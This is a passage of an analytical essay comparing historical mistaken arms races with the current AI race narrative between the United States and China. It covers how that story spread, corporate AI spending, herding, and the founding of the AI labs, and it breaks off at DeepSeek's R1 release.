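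American intelligence had encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, reported in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to tell Moscow that the United States was still secretly developing biological weapons. It is unclear how much difference this made. The Soviet Union had worked on such weapons since the 1920s, and its armed forces wanted them. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who lobbied the leadership for the expansion, also seems to have wanted military money to modernise Soviet biology, which had fallen badly behind under Stalin. The deception may mainly have helped officials justify what they already wanted to do.

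The United States suspected a violation of the treaty after an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. It spent more on biological defence but did not resume making the weapons, so the Soviet belief in an American weapons programme never came true. Ken Alibek, deputy head of the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had believed in the American one until he inspected its supposed sites in December 1991 and found no sign of it. According to Alibek, officials in Moscow still wanted a report saying that it existed. President Yeltsin ordered an end to the Russian programme in 1992, though Western governments have doubted that the military fully complied.

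### Rivals who really were racing

Governments also underrate real rivals. In the summer of 1949, CIA analysts thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. Five months later, President Truman ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb to go ahead, against the advice of Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists. The Soviets were already studying a hydrogen bomb too. Underestimating a rival can therefore also speed up an arms race, because the surprise is frightening.

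The United States and other Western governments also misjudged the Soviet biological weapons programme. They had suspicions about it but did not grasp its size until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme had been much larger than Western intelligence had realised. In 2002 American analysts wrongly concluded that Iraq had restarted it, perhaps partly because they did not want to underestimate it again.

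| Case | Belief | Reality | Rival's response | After the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval scare, 1909 | Germany would have 17–21 dreadnoughts by spring 1912 | It had 10 | Kept to its existing schedule; added ships in 1912 | Britain had already paid for most of its extra ships |
| German bomb, 1939–45 | Germany might get the bomb first | No large programme after 1942 | None from Germany; the Soviet Union began its own | Work continued, with Japan as the target |
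| Soviet atomic test, 1949 | First bomb most likely in 1953 | Tested in August 1949 | Already studying a hydrogen bomb | The United States pressed ahead with a hydrogen bomb |
| Bomber gap, 1955–58 | 700 Soviet heavy bombers by 1959 | Fewer than 200 | Turned to missiles, probably for other reasons | The United States cut its production goal |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Hundreds of Soviet ICBMs by about 1961 | About four | Larger build-up later; cause disputed | The American build-up continued |
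| Soviet biological weapons, 1970s–92 | A secret American programme | The United States had ended it | No new American weapons | Russia ordered an end, after the Soviet collapse |

### What the cases can support

A false belief about a rival can start or enlarge a weapons programme. Belief in a German bomb is the clearest example, because scientists such as Rotblat gave it as their reason for joining the Manhattan Project. In the other cases, the believers also had real rivals or other motives, and might have built many of the same weapons anyway.

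Correcting the belief often failed to stop the programme, but the bomber gap is a partial exception. The U-2 photographs arrived before Boeing had built most of the planes, and President Eisenhower was willing to refuse the Air Force. At Los Alamos, the correction came when the bomb was nearly ready and the government had another use for it. This suggests that a correction is more likely to work if it comes early and reaches a leader who wants to spend less, though one case is weak evidence.

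The rival's response is the hardest part to prove. Germany had set its shipbuilding schedule before the British scare, and the Soviets had reasons to prefer missiles to bombers. The best-supported response is the Soviet atomic programme, but the original fear was about a different country. None of these cases provides good evidence for Merton's whole sequence.

These cases also can't show how often fears of a rival turn out to be false. People remember mistaken races because they were mistakes, and tend to describe a correct alarm as good judgement. To estimate the rate, a historian would need to count every occasion on which officials believed a rival was racing, including the times when they were right and the times when they did nothing. Most of the cases are also American or British, partly because those governments have opened many of their files.

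### A warning to AI researchers

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on global risks, has used Szilárd and Daniel Ellsberg as warnings for people who work on AI. As an analyst at RAND in the late 1950s, Ellsberg thought he was helping to prevent a Soviet surprise attack. He worked 70-hour weeks and did not join the pension scheme because he doubted he would live to benefit from it. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had made the world less safe by concentrating on an imaginary threat. Belfield sees the same urgency and sense of mission among people worried about AI, and fears that they could come to believe in an "AGI gap" and support a crash programme to close it. Some AI labs were founded partly out of fear of what others might build.

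Belfield concludes that experts should make sure a rival is racing before they support a crash programme, be suspicious when others insist on secrecy, and remember that such programmes need their help. Secrecy kept Rotblat from telling his colleagues why he was leaving, and it kept the White House from showing Congress the photographs that disproved the bomber gap. Some members of Congress suspected that officials had lowered the estimates to save money.

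Belfield acknowledges that the two stories do not show how common mistaken races are. He also thinks the atomic scientists were arguably right to begin, given what they knew, so his warning applies most clearly to continuing a race after the evidence has changed. Some of his claims about the consequences are speculative, such as his suggestion that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. He and a co-author make a more general case in *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. It uses the political scientist Charles Glaser's idea of "suboptimal arming", a build-up that does not suit a state's actual security situation.

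An AGI gap would be harder to check for than a bomber gap. Photographs could show whether an airfield held Bison bombers. Satellites can find large data centres, but they cannot show what the computers are doing or how good the resulting AI is, and better software can get more out of the same chips. An analyst who judged a rival's progress from its chip purchases could be misled, as the Admiralty was by Krupp's purchases of nickel. But companies sell or publish many of their models, so outsiders can test them directly, which analysts in the 1950s could not do with Soviet missiles. Unreleased models and a government's intentions are much harder to observe.

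Even good information might not settle the matter, because people disagree about what would count as AGI and whether being first would bring lasting dominance, whereas everyone agreed on what counted as a bomber. A government that learned its rival wasn't racing could cancel its own crash programme, as it might cancel an order for bombers, but companies would still have reasons to build better models for their customers.

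## How the AI race story spread

A claim about a rival's AI can spread before anyone has shown whether it is true. In *Narrative Economics*, the economist Robert Shiller (2017) proposed using the mathematics of epidemics to study popular stories. This approach helps explain how a story can catch on or die out, but not whether it changes what people do.

### Stories as epidemics

Shiller borrowed a model of infectious disease that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick developed in 1927. It divides a population into three groups. S is the share of people who have not heard a story, I is the share who are spreading it, and R is the share who have heard it and lost interest. Three equations give the rate at which each share changes:

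- dS/dt = −cSI
- dI/dt = cSI − rI
- dR/dt = rI

Here c measures how easily the story passes from a spreader to someone new, and r is the rate at which spreaders lose interest. The number of spreaders grows as long as cS is greater than r.

Suppose that 10 people in a town of 1,000 are telling a story, with c at 0.4 a week and r at 0.2. In the first week they win over about 4 new tellers (0.4 × 0.99 × 10) and 2 tellers lose interest (0.2 × 10), so the story grows. Once half the town has heard it, tellers lose interest as fast as new ones join (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), and the number telling it peaks at about 160. The story fades after reaching about 800 people in total. If people tired of it faster, with r at 0.5, 5 tellers would drop out in the first week and only about 4 would join. The story would fade after reaching about 45 people, including the original 10.

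A company that pays for advertising can raise c. A new Chinese AI model can get people talking about China again after they have lost interest, but the basic model predicts only one rise and one fall. The basic model also assumes that everyone is equally good at spreading a story. That assumption fits a joke better than an argument about AI policy, because a few people have direct influence on ministers and generals.

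The model also doesn't explain why a story catches on. According to the Cato Institute's review *Narrative Economics*, Shiller thinks several stories may need to come together. Americans who heard about an AI race with China already knew the story of the space race, and they heard it as a trade war was beginning.

The main criticism of this approach is that a story may follow events without causing them. Shiller accepted that people might cut their spending in reaction to a recession itself, and he knew of no controlled experiment proving that changes in narratives cause changes in the economy. Similarly, talk of an AI race and spending on AI could rise together because either encouraged the other, or because Chinese advances caused both. Knowing who said what, when, and whether their listeners believed them helps to tell these explanations apart.

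### A Chinese plan and an American alarm

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is probably the fullest history of the AI race story. It traces how technology companies used the story to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Much of Transformer's article on Silicon Valley and Washington is based on this history.

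Accounts of the AI race begin in 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles noticed at once. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as important as the space race.

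Elisabeth Siegel, an Oxford researcher who studies the origins of the race story, thinks many Americans misread the plan. On the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Siegel described it as a "dreamy shopping list" from a government that saw itself as an underdog, with little detail about how to carry it out. Some of the confusion came from translation. Chinese has no articles, so a line that English readers took as a goal to be *the* leading AI power may have meant only *a* leading one. Some readers also took a term in a passage on basic research to mean AGI, when it may have meant general-purpose models.

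But Americans did not invent the rivalry. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes the plan, under which China should "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in a new stage of international competition. A reader could reasonably find that worrying in any translation, although it doesn't describe a race to AGI.

McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) argues that older ideas about China made the story easier to believe. One is the "clash of civilisations", which treats China and the West as naturally opposed and so makes cooperation look hopeless. Another is the "Yellow Peril", an old European and American fear of being overrun or controlled by China. These ideas might explain why some readers saw a long-planned bid for domination in a vague policy document. However, Americans had similar fears about German bombs and Soviet missiles, so a story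 of this kind can spread without racial prejudice. There are also non-racial reasons to worry about AI built under an authoritarian government.

### Two messengers

In the same year as the plan, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. When officials asked for a source, Altman replied, "I've heard things," according to a 2026 New Yorker report repeated in Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. An official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, according to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026).

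The story failed at the first of the four links because the officials checked it and did not believe it. Altman's claim was about a particular secret project, which intelligence agencies can investigate. The broader claim that China is catching up and intends to win is much harder to disprove.

The New Yorker also reported that OpenAI had considered a "countries plan" to play world leaders against one another. According to the New Yorker's account, as summarized in PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees discussed resigning. OpenAI said it had been thinking about ways to encourage cooperation between nations. If the magazine is right, some people at the company considered starting a contest between governments, which goes further than telling governments that they are already in one.

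Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had more success. Siegel recalled on the podcast that Schmidt had once doubted China's prospects, but by the end of 2017 was warning forcefully that China was beating the United States at AI. Schmidt was already on a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation and knew many of the people he needed to persuade. He suggested a national commission on AI and security, the defence secretary James Mattis wrote a letter in support, and Schmidt became its chairman.

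The resulting National Security Commission on AI published its final report in 2021. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the report's warning that America's technological predominance was "under threat". The commission wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and to work more closely with the companies that sold it. It also wanted tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Siegel believes the report introduced competitive language among policymakers and helped push aside a growing movement for AI ethics. But Siegel also thinks so many people were making claims about AI and China that the story didn't depend on one or two of them.

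### The story acquires a finish line

The story was at first about general leadership in technology, a contest with no obvious end. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to Transformer, three ideas became popular in Washington: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. Together, these ideas turned the story into one about a race that somebody could win permanently.

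The best-known statement of this version is *Situational Awareness*, an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity to beat China, and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He also warned that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, which implies that it had not yet done so. The essay was therefore more a forecast of a race with China than a report of one. Someone who shared the forecast might have worried that a widely read essay about beating China would help wake the party up.

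Shortly afterwards Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, which invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. According to Transformer, it reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. These investments suggest that Aschenbrenner sincerely expected AI to need a great deal of computing power. They are weaker evidence of what he believed about China, because they could pay off if American companies built data centres to compete with one another.

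Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a related proposal the same year in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under what he called an "entente strategy", a group of democracies would develop AI quickly while denying their rivals the best chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in exchange for becoming liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a superior military. Amodei credited the idea to a draft from RAND.

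In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official American body, recommended that the United States start an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Altman had described a Chinese project of that kind seven years earlier. Katzke and Futerman wrote in January 2025 that the recommendation had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy, and that the usual view in Washington was still that America should keep a general technological lead.

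That same month, Axios reported on background conversations with senior Biden administration officials. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces a passage from the report, which says the officials also had concerns about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but were "unusually blunt in private" that every move was meant to keep China from getting ahead in AI. By then, many officials seem to have accepted that there was a race, even if few of them wanted a crash programme to build AGI.

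### Advertisements, submissions and accusations

The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War." The advertisement linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Later that year, the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about an AI race with China.

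OpenAI used the story in its comments on the administration's AI Action Plan. The company mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal, including one to relax copyright limits on the material OpenAI uses to train its models. A race with China seems unlikely to be the main reason for all of these proposals, since some would have helped OpenAI just as much if China had no AI industry.

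Politicians from both parties said much the same thing. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the Republican Ted Cruz said at a Senate hearing in May 2025 that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman, who was testifying, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

In May 2026, Wired reported that Build American AI, a non-profit linked to the political fund Leading the Future, was secretly spreading messages that praised AI and stoked fear of China. The fund's backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (People's Daily Online, 2026) then presented the report as an example of the United States exaggerating the Chinese threat. People's Daily Online is a Chinese state outlet and has its own reasons to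 say this, but it was able to rely on American journalism.

The story was still common in the autumn of 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who in August stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and Trump, who announced that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Jensen Huang of Nvidia gave a version that didn't mention China, telling foreign officials at a G20 meeting that the worst outcome would be "that you are left behind", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He was advising them to use AI, which would probably mean buying more of Nvidia's chips.

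Some people who told the race story had also begun to use it against critics of the AI industry. Siegel (2026) collected several examples in *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation*. Trump described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said that only China was happy about it. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the debate over data centres "a documented psyop" and linked it to Chinese state media. David Sacks argued that the lack of similar "doomer" groups in China suggested the American campaign for a pause was manufactured.

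Siegel did not try to judge whether these accusations were true. China may well encourage opposition to American data centres, and many Americans may oppose them anyway. But people who accept the accusations have a reason to distrust anyone who questions the race. This could make a mistaken belief about China harder to correct.

### Counting race talk

The press was already describing AI as a competition before the Chinese plan of 2017. Among more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019, the number that did so grew, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. The count includes competition between companies, so the early peak may have had little to do with China. Readers would still have come across the idea more often by 2019, because the press was writing far more about AI.

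Most of these articles used competition to explain the state of the world. A growing share used it to argue for a change or criticised the comparison itself. In the United States, people from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department most often used it to call for action. That fits the history Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues describe, though it can't show which of the three groups persuaded the others. Outside the United States, the French and Russian governments invoked competition most often.

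Liu and Widder's *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026) compares how officials and ordinary internet users in the United States and China talked about DeepSeek in the months after it released its R1 model. American official documents presented the Nvidia chips behind the model as evidence that export controls were leaking, while the Chinese state news agency Xinhua presented them as evidence that the controls had failed. Users of the American site Reddit talked about Nvidia's share price, and engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu noted that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

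Officials in both countries thus told a story of national rivalry that interested them more than it interested the public. Xinhua even described R1 as putting China in the lead, with America following. This seems to conflict with Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, also quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, that the stronger forms of the race story are promoted almost only in the West. The claim can still be true if "stronger forms" means a race to AGI and permanent dominance. Boasting about a successful product is a weaker form, but an American official who reads it may not make the distinction.

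Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. American export controls led Nvidia to design a weaker chip for China, DeepSeek built a successful model with it, and American officials treated that success as a reason for more controls. This resembles the fourth link, but comparing language can't establish whether DeepSeek would have built such a model without the controls.

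### How the story reached officials

People often carried the story into government by changing jobs. Transformer, citing Wired, traces the October 2022 export controls to a few officials who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked with Schmidt's commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became technology advisers at the White House.

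Some of these institutions also shared a funder, Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. It supported the Georgetown centre, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It had also given $30 million to OpenAI, and the foundation's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. However, organisations with the same funder can disagree about the race. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the criticism of the race story and disclosed the connection.

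The network changed when Trump took office. Michael Kratsios came to the White House from Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz. Vice President JD Vance had worked for the investor Peter Thiel, who gave $15 million to support Vance's Senate campaign. Several of the new officials doubted that AGI was near. The new officials still spoke of a race, but they often wanted to sell American technology widely, whereas their predecessors had wanted to restrict it.

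Companies also had direct access to governments. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) argues that governments treat technology executives as impartial experts because they run AI companies, even though their position gives them an obvious interest in the advice. Executives know things that officials need to know, but an official without much technical knowledge may be unable to tell expert advice from self-interested advice. Few executives have any special knowledge of China.

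*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* reports that industry witnesses in the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024 were the first to link lightly regulated AI to American values, and that several senators then took up the idea. This order suggests that the witnesses had some influence. But senators had already been citing AI competition for years to call for action, so some of them may have been inclined to agree before they heard the witnesses.

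The history by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues has the same uncertainty. As Transformer presents it, their case rests mainly on public statements, considered alongside the speakers' careers, funding and policy goals. This is good evidence of who told the story and what they asked for, but weaker evidence of influence, because when a company gets a policy it lobbied for, the government may have already wanted it. The researchers also looked for uses of the China argument, so readers can't tell how often the same companies relied on other arguments. A stronger test of influence would compare officials who heard a lot from these companies with similar officials who did not.

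### Belief and self-interest

Those who think the race is real have a serious case. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* describes a congressional hearing at which the chairman, John Moolenaar, said China was so desperate for American-designed chips because AI is already changing how countries fight wars and govern themselves. "We cannot afford a future where Beijing dominates this technology," he said. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the hearing that "we are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher". Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first.

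The argument holds even if China is not seeking AGI. If better AI makes an army or an economy stronger, a country that falls behind could lose a war or have to give way in a crisis, even if its rival only wanted useful products. Not everyone who holds this view gains from it. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and is alarmed by both.

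China's demand for chips is weaker evidence than Moolenaar suggested, because Chinese companies would want the best chips for ordinary commercial reasons, just as American ones do. The case gives Washington a good reason to care about its lead, but it doesn't show that China is speeding up because of America, or that a faster American programme would make America safer.

Many of the people who told the story stood to gain from it. Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Zuckerberg went jogging in Tiananmen Square in 2016, when Meta, then called Facebook, was courting the Chinese government. Two years later, facing senators after a scandal over users' data, he warned that restricting American innovation would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. He may have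 sincerely changed his mind, but the new position also suited his company's interests.

There is also evidence of real belief. The Biden officials were blunter about China in private than in public, which suggests that the race was not only a public slogan. Their private remarks were made to reporters, though, so they may still have been trying to make an impression. Siegel pointed to early emails between Altman and Elon Musk in which both seemed truly afraid of superintelligence and did not want Google to control it. Their fear of a rival American company helped create OpenAI.

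Experts on China disagree about how much the belief matters. In *Tech, Rivalry, and Competing Visions of the Future*, a panel on the Sinica podcast, one view was that the technological rivalry is real because both sides believe in it. Samm Sacks replied that "rivalry serves specific actors and specific interests". In Brookings' June 2026 discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, one speaker said that Americans mostly use the race to rationalise policies after the fact, but that some people on both sides do see it as a race and act accordingly.

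If the speaker is right, the story may have changed fewer decisions than its popularity suggests. But a justification that isn't the original motive can still win over people whose votes or money a policy needs. Sacks told Transformer that this is an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

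## What the story does to companies and investors

Companies build most advanced AI, and they would have good reasons to hurry even if nobody had mentioned a race. Any effect of the story is in addition to those reasons.

### Reasons to hurry without a story

The simplest reason for companies to build quickly, whatever their rivals are doing, is that customers want more AI than companies can supply, so they can sell whatever they build. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". Revenue at Azure, the Microsoft business that rents out computing power, had grown 48 per cent in a year, and revenue at Google's equivalent had more than doubled.

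The company with the most customers can also best afford to train the next model, because training costs the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion.

A company may also want to build before its rivals do. Suppose a new data centre would earn 6 if the company built it now, or 10 if it waited a year for cheaper chips. With no rival, the company would wait. But if a rival built first and signed up the customers, the delayed data centre would earn only 2. If the chance of that is q, waiting earns 10 − 8q on average, so building now is better when q exceeds one half. Two companies that reason this way are racing, but if both are right about each other, the race doesn't depend on a false story.

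### What the largest companies spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's calculation in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Much of it went on AI. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year (EconoTimes, *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending*, 2026), up from the about $640 billion they expected in January.

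These are large sums even for such companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, had capital spending of $51.4 billion in the quarter, roughly 40 per cent of its revenue, which was running at about half a trillion dollars a year. The spending is less reckless than this share makes it look, because the equipment lasts for years. According to Alphabet, about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of six years, and the rest went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. If the data centres last 20 years on average, the quarter's spending, spread over these useful lives, comes to about $6.5 billion a year.

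But the cash goes out immediately. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

When executives explain this spending to investors, they mostly talk about customers. Andy Jassy of Amazon called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and predicted that the company's cloud business could grow by more than 40 per cent in each of the next two years. Fitzgerald counted how often executives mentioned superintelligence on calls with investors and found no mentions at Amazon or Google. Investors want to hear about revenue, so the count is weak evidence of what executives believe in private. But they evidently don't need a race to superintelligence to justify spending on this scale.

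Some of the spending would continue even if the executives changed their minds. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed $924 billion to future purchases and another $152 billion to other obligations, including leases that had not begun.

### The fear of building too little

A company that is unsure of future demand can build too much or too little. Suppose it loses 1 unit of money if it builds a data centre that nobody needs, and forgoes 3 units of profit if it fails to build one that customers would have used. Building is the better bet if the chance of needing the data centre is above 25 per cent, so a sensible company may build one that it probably won't need. If being late also meant losing the market for good, the forgone profit might be 99 units, and any chance above 1 per cent would justify building. The race narrative can push companies to build by making them expect a larger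 loss from being late.

Executives have made the same argument in public. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai of Google told investors that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He added that Google could use spare data centres elsewhere in its business, so his reason did not depend wholly on rivals. The same month, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said many companies might well be overbuilding. He said each was still acting rationally, because a company that fell behind would be poorly positioned for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. In September 2025 he said misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but he saw more risk in building too slowly.

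Zuckerberg's argument relies on beliefs that nobody can check yet, about when superintelligence will arrive and whether latecomers could catch up. Stories can influence a company's decisions most when the facts are this uncertain. But an executive who has already decided to spend the money would still need a reason to give shareholders, so such remarks are only moderate evidence of motive.

### Optimism in annual reports

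Economists have tried to measure how much stories influence companies in general. In *The Macroeconomics of Narratives*, Flynn and Sastry (2024) studied about 100,000 annual reports that American public companies filed between 1995 and 2018. They counted positive and negative words, using lists designed for financial writing, and labelled a company optimistic in any year when its balance of positive over negative words was above the median for the whole sample.

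They then compared each company's hiring in its optimistic and pessimistic years, after allowing for industry-wide changes. Employment grew about 3.6 percentage points faster in the optimistic years. The gap was still 2.5 points after allowing for productivity, debt, share returns and other measures of how the company was doing. Investment rose by a comparable amount.

Flynn and Sastry found that productivity at optimistic companies grew no faster afterwards, while share returns and profitability got worse. These companies should have done better if their managers were optimistic because they knew something good was coming. Managers who wrote optimistic reports were also somewhat more likely to forecast higher sales than they achieved, though few companies published forecasts that the researchers could use. The researchers also looked at companies that had changed chief executive because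 of death, illness or voluntary retirement, which should have little to do with business prospects. Changes in optimism that came with the new chief executive had similar effects on hiring.

Optimism also spread between companies. When the share of optimistic companies rose by 10 percentage points, any given company was about 3 percentage points more likely to be optimistic the next year. Flynn and Sastry put these estimates into a model of the whole economy and concluded that falling optimism accounted for 32 per cent of the lost output in the early 2000s recession and 18 per cent in the 2007 to 2009 recession. The recession figures are less certain than the hiring results because they depend on assumptions about how one company's expansion raises demand for another's products.

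This is probably the best evidence that Shiller's contagious stories change what companies do as well as what they say, but it doesn't measure a race narrative. A company that wrote at length about the danger of losing to its rivals might well have counted as pessimistic. And because Flynn and Sastry removed anything that affected a whole industry in the same year, a story that reached every AI company at once would not show up in their hiring estimate. The IMF's *How Animal Spirits Affect the Economy* (2025), a summary of their research, lists excitement about AI among the narratives they measured, but that is different from fear of a competitor.

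Corporate storytelling can also be informative. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) examined the quarterly calls in which executives discuss results with analysts. It found that the executives' narratives contained additional information about how the business was doing, and that analysts took it into account. An investor who listens to a chief executive's story about AI may therefore learn something, even if annual reports in general are too cheerful.

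### Sharing the blame

Managers can also follow one another without being persuaded of anything. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they privately know.

Suppose, for example, that half of all managers are good judges, half are not, and nobody knows which are which. The good judges all read the evidence the same way and are right three times out of four. The others guess at random and are right half the time. If two managers make the same investment and it fails, shareholders who assume that each used their own judgement should still give each an even chance of being a good judge, because good judges make the same mistakes. If one manager was wrong and the other was right, the chance that the first is a good judge falls to one in six. So a manager who privately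 doubts that a data centre will pay may protect their career by building it if other companies are building theirs.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding depended on good managers having similar information. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that herding can occur without this in nearly all versions of their model. Herding may therefore be possible in more situations than the original paper implied.

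There seems to be no study of whether herding has raised spending on AI. Herding would be hard to tell from racing, since in both cases companies spend more after seeing others do so. But the two should look different if a few respected companies cut back. Managers who had only been copying others could then cut too without embarrassment, whereas a company determined to win would see a chance to get ahead.

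### Why people started OpenAI and Anthropic

The best written evidence that fear of a rival moved people to act comes from the founding of the labs. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which they started in December 2015.

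Other emails from the case link this fear to particular decisions. In February 2016 Musk told colleagues to offer recruits more money, because otherwise OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind", Google's AI lab. In September 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk they shared his worry that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an AGI dictatorship. These emails were private, which makes them better evidence of belief than a speech to Congress. Even so, Altman was asking for help from a very rich man known to worry about Google.

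The founders were right that Google was ahead. DeepMind was already trying to build AGI, and in March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. But the case for starting a competitor depended partly on whether Google would use AGI to dominate everyone else, which the founders could not know.

Microsoft's decision to back OpenAI also began with a rival's real lead. In June 2019 its technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" after examining how far Microsoft trailed Google. He had earlier dismissed some of the AI labs' achievements as stunts, but Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce one of Google's language models. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted to invest. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI the next month. The email became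 public as an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google.

Google later sped up too. It had built chatbots but not released them widely. Soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, CNBC reported that Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, had told staff that the company was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" because wrong answers could hurt its reputation. Google announced a rival chatbot within weeks, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". Google merged its two main AI labs in April 2023.

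OpenAI's founders started it partly to keep Google from reaching AGI first, and OpenAI's success gave Google a reason to hurry. This comes closer to Merton's sequence than any of the weapons cases, because the rival the founders feared was the one that responded. It is still not a clear case, because Google was a serious competitor from the beginning, so the founders' belief was not simply false. Google was also responding to a popular product that threatened its search business.

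Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. In a 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic warned that rapid progress could set off competitive races in which companies or nations deployed untrustworthy systems. It also argued that safety researchers needed to work on the most capable models, which is a reason to build them. According to the statement, Anthropic trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude once the gap between the model and what was already public had narrowed. Worry about a race therefore delayed the release until rivals' releases removed the reason to wait.

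By that time Anthropic was using a version of the race story to raise money. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on an investor presentation in which the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". An investor who believed this had a strong reason to fund faster development immediately.

Altman and the founders of Anthropic both started from the premise that somebody would build powerful AI whether or not they did. Each new lab that acted on that premise made it more likely to be true.

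### DeepSeek and the chip shares

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised investors and rival executives by releasing R1, a model that was free to download and did about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model at about $5.6 million. That figure excluded staff, earlier experiments and buying the chips, but many people took it as the cost of matching Silicon Valley.

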